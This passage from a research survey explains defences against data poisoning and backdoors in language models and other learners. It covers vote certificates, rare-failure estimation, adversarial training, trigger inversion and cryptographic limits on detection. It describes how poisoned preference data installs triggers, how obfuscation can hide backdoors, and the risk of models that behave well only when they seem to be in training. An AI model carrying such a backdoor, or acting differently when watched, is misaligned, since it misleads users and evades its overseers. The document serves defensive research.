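A defence can work against real attacks too large for its certificate to cover. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned about 10% of the preference data with the attack from PoisonBench, using the phrase "What do you think?" as the trigger. Attack success is again the increase in how often triggered answers mention the attacker's chosen subject. For OLMo-1B and the target "Tesla", attack success was 48.9% with a single model and 5.7% with the 20-model vote. The vote reduced attack success in all 24 combinations of model, target and sampling temperature, to 5.7% at most.

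The certificate can't explain this, because 10% of the data is far more than nine examples and would normally reach every shard. The shard models may not have trained long enough to learn the backdoor. Each trained for only 250 steps, with a reduced learning rate for the first 100 as a warm-up, while the single model trained for 5,000. Training one model on all the data for 250 steps would have tested this explanation. Voting on each token could also remove mentions of Tesla if the poisoned models put them in different places.

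Wang and Feizi's image experiments show that voting doesn't always help. They added a black square to some training images and labelled all the altered images as one class. The table gives the share of test images with the square that the models assigned to that class.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | Single model | 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large square | 32 (0.0025%) | 70.3% | 22.5% |
| Large square | 128 (0.01%) | 95.0% | 83.5% |
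| Large square | 384 (0.03%) | 98.3% | 97.3% |
| One pixel | 1,281 (0.1%) | 67.4% | 0.4% |

Splitting the data keeps the poisoned share of each shard roughly constant but reduces the number of poisoned images in it. Wang and Feizi found that voting helps when an attack needs a minimum number of poisoned examples to work. A single-pixel trigger is hard to learn from 80 poisoned images, roughly the number each of the 16 models received. The large square is so easy to learn that 24 were enough. A secret word in a prompt is probably closer to the large square than to the pixel in how easily a model learns it.

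### A certificate for clean prompts doesn't cover triggered ones

Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors among the problems their work leaves open. Their threat model covers changes to the training data. They acknowledge that such changes may create triggers, but they don't treat adding a trigger to a prompt as a separate ability of the attacker.

This is more cautious than Wang and Feizi's position that vote certificates cover backdoors. The proof supports their position because it holds for any prompt, with or without a trigger. But a developer benefits only by calculating the certificate for the triggered prompt itself, and the published results are for clean test prompts.

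Suppose a developer certifies 99.99% of a clean test set against 1,000 changes to the training data. The remaining 0.01% equals the share of prompts that mention quinces, so every quince prompt could be uncertified. A secret string wouldn't appear in the test set. Reporting the share of certified prompts turns a per-input guarantee back into an average, which can again miss a backdoor triggered only by rare or untested prompts.

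To close this gap, the developer has to calculate the certificate for every prompt the assistant receives in use and decide what happens when the radius is too small. The assistant could refuse to answer or ask a person to check. An attacker might then make it refuse triggered prompts, which is usually less harmful than making it obey them. The developer also has to run the full set of models for every user, so the guarantee brings the delay seen in the tool-calling experiment.

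The certificate also doesn't account for backdoors in the starting model. All 500 tool-calling models began as copies of the same pretrained model. If that model contained a backdoor, as in the pretraining attacks described earlier, all 500 might give the attacker's answer. The vote would then be unanimous, and the attacker's answer would get the maximum radius.

A stable answer can be useless even without an attack. When Ghitu and Wicker let the models vote on five-token phrases, the certificates became stronger towards the end of an answer. They found that this was because the models tended to fall back on stock refusals, which are all alike.

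### Certifying that an answer is correct

In *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) give an extreme example of a classifier that is stable but not necessarily correct. It ignores its training data and labels every input negative, so its certified radius is unlimited. They propose a stricter guarantee, in which a *robustly-reliable* learner gives a corruption level with each prediction. The prediction must be correct as long as the corrupt share of the training data is no higher than that level and the true rule belongs to a known class. The learner can also abstain.

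The algorithm considers both possible labels for the new input. Suppose a spam filter has 10,000 training emails. Of the rules in the class that label a new email spam, the best misclassifies 50 training emails, while the best rule that labels it legitimate misclassifies 300. The filter predicts "spam" and certifies that prediction against up to 299 corrupted training emails. The true rule misclassifies only corrupted emails, so if there are at most 299 of them, it can't be one of the rules that label the new email legitimate.

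Balcan and colleagues calculate that such a learner can be confident on over 80% of inputs when 1% of the data is poisoned, the rules are linear, and the inputs have nine features and are spread evenly through a ball. This percentage is also an average over natural inputs, but it measures how often the learner answers rather than abstains. A rare trigger can make the learner abstain, but it can't cause a confident mistake.

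They also prove that no robustly-reliable learner can do better, using a two-world argument like the earlier one for rare groups. An attacker with a 1% budget can force the learner to abstain on a new input whenever some rule in the class correctly labels at least 98% of the training data but mislabels that input. For quinces, the learner nearly always has to abstain, because even with perfectly consistent labellers, a rule that is wrong only on quince prompts would misclassify just ten of the 100,000 honest comparisons.

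Preference labels are inconsistent, so even the true rule misclassifies many honest examples. Balcan and colleagues extend their method to noisy labels, but with a weaker guarantee. An attacker can then cause a confident mistake, but only on inputs that every low-error rule in the class gets wrong.

### When the model can fit anything

A flexible class of rules makes the learner abstain on almost every new input. If two rules fit the training data perfectly but disagree about a new input, the data doesn't determine which is right, even with no corruption. Large neural networks can fit almost any set of labels, so for nearly every new input, some setting of the weights fits the data and gives the opposite answer. This spare capacity leaves room for a backdoor and also prevents the learner from certifying that there isn't one.

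Blum and Saless (2025), in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, deal with this by ranking rules from simple to complex. Given a number b of poisoned examples, their learner returns an answer and two complexity levels. The lower level is the complexity of the simplest rule that gives this answer while misclassifying at most b training examples. The upper level is the complexity of the simplest such rule that gives a different answer. The answer is correct if at most b examples are poisoned and the true rule's complexity is below the upper level.

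In their example, the inputs are points on a line, and a rule's complexity is the number of times its label changes along the line. The table shows the result for one new point.

| Poisoned examples allowed | Answer | Simplest rule that gives it | Simplest rule that disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | + | 7 changes | 9 changes |
| 1 | + | 5 changes | 7 changes |
| 3 | + | 2 changes | 4 changes |
| 5 | + | 1 change | 2 changes |
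| 6 | Either | 1 change | 1 change |
| 7 | − | 0 changes | 1 change |

If no examples are poisoned, a user who believes the true rule has at most eight changes can rely on the answer. If one example might be poisoned, the user has to believe the rule has at most six changes. With six poisoned examples, the learner abstains.

A backdoor usually makes a rule more complex by adding an exception, so a strict limit on complexity can exclude it. The same limit can also exclude genuine exceptions, so the guarantee depends on how well the user judges the complexity of the true rule.

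Another of their measures allows any rule but treats a label as implausible if the new input is close to examples with other labels. To allow for b poisoned examples, the learner ignores the b nearest examples that contradict each label and measures the distance to the next one. With b = 1,000, it would have to ignore all the quince comparisons, genuine and forged, and judge a quince prompt by its similarity to prompts about other foods.

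These guarantees can take a lot of computation because the general algorithm solves a new training problem for each input. Blum and Saless found faster methods for several complexity measures. They also proved that, for one measure based on the distance between classes, the problem is NP-hard with three or more classes.

Covering rare inputs also takes a lot of data. For points on a line, Blum and Saless show that the learner can certify all but a share u of natural inputs if the number of clean examples is about

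(b + 1) × c / u,

where c is the number of label changes in the true rule. This ignores logarithmic factors and assumes that there is enough data on both sides of each change. With b = 1,000 and c = 10, about 100,000 examples are enough to certify 90% of inputs. To be sure of including a group as rare as the quince prompts, u must be below 0.0001, which takes more than 100 million.

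## Searching a trained model for rare failures and hidden triggers

Vote certificates require the developer to train many models on separate shards of data. A developer who already has one finished model can only examine it, and the simplest way is to try random prompts and look for bad answers.

### How many random tests it takes

The calculation that gave 59 samples for a 5% error rate also works for rarer failures. If a fraction p of prompts makes the model fail, a tester needs about 3/p random prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

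| Trigger | Trigger probability, p | Random prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| The word "quince" | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Something rarer | 1 in a million | 3 million |
| One particular string, if every prompt contains 20 random letters | 5 in 10²⁹ | 6 × 10²⁸ |
| A string that never occurs | 0 | No number is enough |

Someone also has to notice the failure, and reading three million answers at 30 seconds each would take 25,000 hours. Yet an assistant that handles a million prompts a day would receive a one-in-a-million trigger about once a day, even without an attacker.

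### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024) study low-probability estimation in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Given a model, an exactly specified input distribution and a yes-or-no property of the output, the task is to estimate how often the property holds when it is too rare to show up in a random sample.

Importance sampling tests risky inputs more often than they naturally occur, then reweights the results to correct for this. If half of the test prompts mention quinces instead of the natural 1 in 10,000, quince prompts are 5,000 times as common as normal, so each failure on them counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. If the model fails on all 500 quince prompts in 1,000 tests and on no others, the estimated failure rate is 500/5,000 divided by 1,000, or 0.0001, which matches the true rate.

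In that example, the tester already suspects quinces. Wu and Hilton's methods search for risky inputs without that clue, using gradients that show how changing each token would affect the output. One version treats each position in the input separately. Another takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can also find tokens that matter only in combination.

The alternative, activation extrapolation, can estimate the probability of a rare output without finding an input that causes it. The better of Wu and Hilton's two versions records the model's activations (its internal numbers) just before the output stage for many random inputs. It splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. With 65,536 inputs, this makes about 4.3 billion artificial sets of activations. The estimate is the share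 of these that would produce the rare output. The method assumes the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

Wu and Hilton tested these methods on three small language models with one, two and four layers. As a harmless stand-in for a failure, they used the event that the model ranked a particular token as the most likely next one. They used eight input distributions, such as random English words and random fragments of Python code, and ran 4.3 billion inputs from each to measure the true probability of this event for each token. They then picked tokens for which it was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

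Importance sampling performed best, followed by the recombination method. A simpler extrapolation that fits a bell curve was barely better than always guessing the same number. The random walk did better on the larger models, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in them.

Importance sampling can't work when failing inputs are too hard to find, though. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but its probability is easy to calculate if we treat the output as random. Searching for a long secret trigger could be just as hopeless, so they remain interested in extrapolation despite its worse results.

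### Overestimates and underestimates

The ranking depends on how the scoring treats different kinds of error. If x is the true probability divided by the estimate, Wu and Hilton's score is

x − ln x − 1,

where lower is better. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4. An estimate of zero scores infinity, and importance sampling often returns zero because it finds no failing input. To avoid this, Wu and Hilton first adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A developer checking a real model wouldn't know those.

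*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeats the comparison without this adjustment. Its scoring rule stays finite when the estimate is zero, and the user chooses how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. The paper also adds an estimator that works on activations in stages. It starts with a population of typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the rare output, makes slightly altered copies of them, and repeats. If a tenth survive each of seven rounds, the estimated probability is one in ten million.

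When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new estimator beat all the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the recombination method on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the recombination method did better because it tends to overestimate. Importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest outputs.

For someone looking for a backdoor, the worst error is an estimate of zero for a failure that can occur, since it looks like evidence of safety. The method that overestimates is therefore preferable. But neither study included a model with a planted backdoor, and both activation methods extrapolate from the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs. Parulekar and Liu traced some of their estimator's worst underestimates to activations that didn't follow the distribution they had fitted. A trigger could cause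 the same problem by producing activations that can't be predicted from ordinary inputs.

### Training the model to lower the estimate

A good estimate would also be useful for training. If it changes smoothly with the model's weights, the developer can adjust the weights to reduce it.

With importance sampling, only inputs on which the model fails contribute to the estimated failure probability. Reducing the estimate therefore means finding such inputs and training the model not to fail on them. This is adversarial training, the standard remedy for rare failures. Extrapolation gives the developer an estimate to reduce even when nobody has found a failing input. Minimising an estimated failure probability includes adversarial training as a special case but also allows other methods. Wu and Hilton make this argument but don't test it.

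The estimate depends on the input distribution that the developer specifies. If that distribution gives the trigger zero probability, the backdoor does not affect even a perfect estimate. Wu and Hilton suggest a distribution wide enough to give every possible input in deployment at least some probability. They suggest this for a model that behaves well only when it appears to be in training, but the same idea applies to triggers.

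A wide distribution makes the probabilities extremely small. If every test prompt includes 20 random letters, a particular string is about 20 billion billion times rarer than the rarest output that Wu and Hilton tested. The definition of failure also has to exclude ordinary mistakes. If the cooking assistant already wrongly recommends pancakes once in a million prompts, a backdoor with a secret string would not visibly change the total. Wu and Hilton address this by counting only behaviour so extreme that the model would never produce it by accident.

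### Adversarial training against a known family of triggers

Manoj and Blum assume that the developer knows a family of possible triggers, rather than a distribution over them, and that none of these triggers changes the right answer. For images, the family might be every change below a certain size. Adversarial training then minimises the share of training examples that the classifier gets wrong under at least one trigger in the family.

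In Manoj and Blum's spam example, suppose the training data contain 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones, and the attacker adds 100 marked spam messages labelled "not spam". Under ordinary training, a filter can fit every label by classifying marked messages as "not spam". In adversarial training, the developer also tests the filter on the 5,000 original spam messages with the mark added. A filter that follows the mark misclassifies all of them, for an error of about 50%. A filter that ignores the mark misclassifies only the 100 poisoned messages, for an error of about 1%, so adversarial training favors it. This works even though natural emails never contain the mark, because the developer adds it to all of them.

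If the attacker adds 3,000 messages, a filter that ignores the mark has an error of 23%. Clean data would have allowed an error near zero, so the developer can conclude that somebody has tampered with it. Manoj and Blum prove that, with enough data, the developer will very likely either get a classifier that resists every trigger in the family or correctly reject the training set. In their experiment with handwritten digits, the adversarial training error rose with the share of poisoned images, and classifiers with a low training error also resisted triggers on new images.

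They also compare two ways of dealing with poisoned data. *Backdoor filtering* means removing enough poisoned examples for adversarial training to work on the rest. *Robust generalization* means producing a classifier that resists the triggers, by any method. They prove that these are nearly the same problem:

- A filter gives a robust classifier if at most a third of the data is poisoned, because the developer can run adversarial training on whatever the filter leaves.
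- A method that produces robust classifiers also gives a filter, for up to a sixth of the data. This makes sense because a robust classifier disagrees with the poisoned labels, and its disagreements help to show which examples to remove.

Any defence that works in this setting must therefore contain enough information to identify the poisoned examples, even if it has no explicit filtering step. The equivalence concerns how much data the two tasks need, and it extends to computing time only when adversarial training is efficient, as it is for some linear classifiers.

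Applying this to preference learning would be difficult. As with their test that limits the weights, a high training error wouldn't reveal tampering, because honest labels already conflict. The family of triggers is also hard to define for text. It can't include the word "quince", because mentioning quinces can change which answer is best. It can include random strings, but there are too many to try on every prompt, so the developer has to search for the most harmful ones and may miss them. Wu and Hilton note that models trained against one search method are often still vulnerable to another.

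### Removing unfamiliar directions from the input

A different assumption about triggers lets a developer protect a finished policy without retraining it. Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, consider a user who downloads a policy that may contain a backdoor. They assume that the trigger shifts an observation only along directions where ordinary observations hardly vary.

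The user first collects observations from a trigger-free environment and finds the directions in which they vary, which together span the *safe subspace*. The user then projects every new observation onto that subspace before passing it to the policy. For example, if the third coordinate is always zero in clean data, the projection sets it to zero. This removes a trigger that works by changing that coordinate, so the backdoor may remain in the policy but is not activated.

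The theorem guarantees nearly optimal total reward even when triggers are present. To get within g of the optimum, the number of clean interactions must be proportional to

D / ((1 − γ)⁴ g²),

where D is the number of coordinates in an observation and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. With D = 160, γ = 0.99, g = 1 and a constant of 1, this is 16 billion, for a task in which the largest possible total is 100.

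*ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to software that manages mobile phone networks. It used the same values of D and γ and needed far less data. With triggers confined to unfamiliar directions, projection restored all the reward lost to four kinds of attack, even with a sample size of eight. But the task was easy, because the policy had just two actions and one was always harmful. A rule that always chose the other would probably have done about as well.

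In a second, more informative experiment, Uddin and colleagues let the triggers alter the same measurements that the policy normally relies on. The next table shows how much of each trigger's length lay outside the safe subspace, and how much of the lost reward each of two defences recovered. The second defence is an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reconstruct clean observations.

| Attack | Trigger outside the safe subspace | Recovered by projection | Recovered by autoencoder |
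|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

Projection failed against three of the four attacks. The autoencoder did much better, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

A trigger can lie inside the safe subspace even if it never occurs naturally. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) showed this in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* with the Atari game Breakout, in which the player knocks tiles out of a wall. Bharti and colleagues had used a white square in the corner of the screen as the trigger, and projection removed it. Vyas and colleagues instead used a missing tile where the game would not in practice produce a gap. Projection did not remove the gap because missing tiles are a normal part of the game, so the backdoor still worked.

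The same could happen with words if a system represents a prompt by which words it contains. "Quince" and "submarine" may each be familiar, and a prompt containing both would then fall within the range of familiar prompts, even if nobody has ever used the two together.

Vyas and colleagues propose monitoring the policy's activations instead. In a maze game, a detector trained only on clean episodes caught up to 92% of episodes with triggers and raised false alarms in 3% of clean ones. If one episode in 10,000 contained a trigger, the detector would raise about 300 false alarms for each correct one.

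### A game between attacker and defender

These defences all fail when their assumptions about triggers are wrong. Christiano and colleagues ask what a defender can achieve without restricting what the trigger looks like. They define a game with four steps:

1. The attacker chooses an input distribution and an original function from a known class.
2. A trigger is drawn at random from that distribution.
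3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must give a different answer on the trigger but may differ from the original on at most a share p of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with an ordinary random input, or the backdoored function with its trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can inspect the whole function and run it on as many random inputs as time allows. A class of functions is *defendable* if some defender strategy wins with high probability against every attacker.

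The trigger must be random, or the attacker could swap the roles of the original and backdoored functions. Suppose every function in a class outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could start with the function that outputs 1 there, then "backdoor" it by moving the 1 to a random input. With or without a backdoor, the defender would see a function whose 1 is at a random input, along with a second, unrelated random input.

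With unlimited computing time, the defender can run the suspect function on about 1/(5p) random inputs, train a fresh model on the results, and check whether the two agree on the input in question. The defender then repeats this with new samples. At p = 0.0001, each sample contains 2,000 inputs and has only about an 18% chance of including any that the backdoor affects. If most of the fresh models disagree with the suspect function, the input is probably a trigger.

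This strategy wins with probability at least about

1 − 15Vp,

where V is the VC dimension of the class. With V = 50, that is 92.5% for p = 0.0001 and over 99.9% for p = one in a million. Christiano and colleagues prove that no strategy can do better by more than a constant factor in the error.

Rarity helps the defender here, although it weakens every guarantee about averages. A function that follows a simple rule on all but a very few inputs is unusual in its class, and a model trained on its typical behaviour will probably not reproduce the exceptions. For a network with a billion weights, V is probably at least a billion, so p would have to be well below one in 15 billion. Quinces are much more common than that. A random 20-letter string is rare enough, but a real attacker chooses the string instead of drawing it at random.

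### When finding the trigger takes too much computation

The general strategy can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast defence exists whenever a fast learning algorithm does, because the defender can use that algorithm to train the fresh models. They also construct a class that is easy to defend but hard to learn, so the reverse doesn't hold.

Decision trees are a natural case in which defence is faster than any learning algorithm could be. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input and ends at a leaf that gives the answer. When inputs are uniformly random, a leaf reached after k tests covers a share 2^(−k) of them. A backdoor that affects very few inputs usually has to be in a leaf reached after many tests, so the defender rejects any input that needs too many.

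In a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most about 0.1% of random inputs need 20 questions or more. If the backdoored tree also has 1,000 leaves and differs from the original on less than about one in a trillion inputs, its trigger will need at least 20 questions in at least 99.9% of cases. Rejecting inputs that need 20 questions or more therefore catches nearly all triggers and very few ordinary inputs.

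The negative result covers all logical circuits of reasonable size, a much broader class. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast strategy does noticeably better than guessing. In the proof, the original circuit produces answers that look random to anyone without a secret key. The attacker reverses the answer on the trigger and then obfuscates the circuit, rewriting it so that its workings reveal nothing beyond its behaviour. The defender can see the answer on the trigger but can't tell whether it has been reversed.

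### Installing a trigger rule means learning it

In this game the attacker writes the backdoored function directly. Someone who submits poisoned comparisons can't do this, because ordinary training has to produce the backdoor from labelled examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* shows that this restriction makes a large difference.

The paper concerns the trigger rule, which determines whether an input activates the backdoor. The rule could be "contains the word quince" or something much more complicated. Blocking one triggering prompt doesn't help if the attacker can easily produce another, so the defender wants to recover the whole rule.

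The central lemma says that a training procedure that installs a trigger rule from labelled examples is itself a learning algorithm for that rule. The proof is short:

1. The attacker supplies inputs labelled according to whether they satisfy the rule, and training turns them into a backdoored model.
2. To classify a new input, anyone can run the model on it and see whether the backdoor activates.
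3. If the backdoor misses 5% of triggered inputs and activates on 2% of clean ones, this classifier makes exactly those errors, so it has learned the rule to that accuracy.

Poisoning therefore can't install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn. If poisoning can install a rule, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker can repeat the training and recover the rule. A secret key doesn't change this. Either the key affects the model only through the labels, or it is part of the input, where the defender can read it. The lemma also covers poisoned preference data if the training procedure is taken to include the whole process from comparisons to policy.

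The paper tests this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. An input satisfies the easy rule if the number in one secret position is at least 512. It satisfies the hard rule if multiplying each number by a secret weight and adding the results gives a sum whose remainder, after dividing by 1,024, is at least 512. The attacker and defender get equal numbers of labelled examples, including 10,000 triggers in the largest test. The accuracies below are on new inputs, where guessing would give 0.50.

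| Rule | Model | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Easy | All four models | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
| Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Hard | All four models | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |

With the hard rule, the models still scored 0.82 to 0.87 on their training examples, so they had memorised many of them. An attacker who reused one of those inputs exactly might activate the backdoor. The lemma doesn't rule this out, because it counts a rule as installed only if it works on new inputs.

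Three published attacks, based on sentence structure, writing style and word statistics, gave similar results. The attacker's accuracy was between 0.79 and 0.90, and the defender's accuracy was within 0.02 of the attacker's for each attack.

### Getting examples of the trigger

The defender needs labelled examples of triggered inputs to recover the rule, and getting them may be the hardest part. The cooking assistant's training data contain about 1,000 forged quince comparisons, but nothing marks them as forged. A complaint about pancakes might lead the developer to them. If the trigger were a writing style, one complaint would reveal much less.

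Trigger inversion can produce examples without waiting for an incident, by using the model's weights to search for inputs that cause a suspicious output. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* tests this with triggers made of one or more strings, all of which must be present. With one or two strings, examples found by inversion worked as well as correctly labelled ones. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search was also given the exact sentence that the attacker had trained the model to produce, which a real developer might not have.

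Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* on a US intelligence research programme that began running backdoor-detection competitions in 2020. They describe trigger inversion as arguably the most successful approach, but consider traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for large language models because there are so many possible inputs and triggers can be so subtle. The programme also found "natural" backdoors, which models acquire by learning misleading shortcuts from clean data, so finding a trigger doesn't prove that anyone planted it. Removing a backdoor completely without damaging normal performance remains an unsolved problem.

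The lemma doesn't apply to attackers who can edit a model's weights directly, and these attackers can use cryptographic methods to make some backdoors infeasible to detect.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* avoids the need for examples by correcting the model's answers without looking for a trigger at all. The idea is easiest to see for an exactly linear function f, which satisfies

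f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

for every r. To get the answer on a suspicious input x, the defender picks r at random and runs the model on x + r and r instead. If inputs are spread evenly over a suitable range, each of these looks like an ordinary random input, even when x is the trigger. A backdoor that affects a share p of inputs then spoils the answer with probability at most 2p.

This works only because the defender knows what kind of function the model should be computing. According to Christiano and colleagues, the paper's methods for correcting single answers work for functions that are almost linear or almost polynomial. These methods only require running the model, and they aim for answers that are accurate on average. The paper's methods for producing a whole clean model work for functions whose behaviour is mostly described by a few simple wave-like patterns. A language model's answers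 to cooking questions have no known structure of either kind, so a developer couldn't work out the right answer to a prompt about quinces by combining answers to random prompts.
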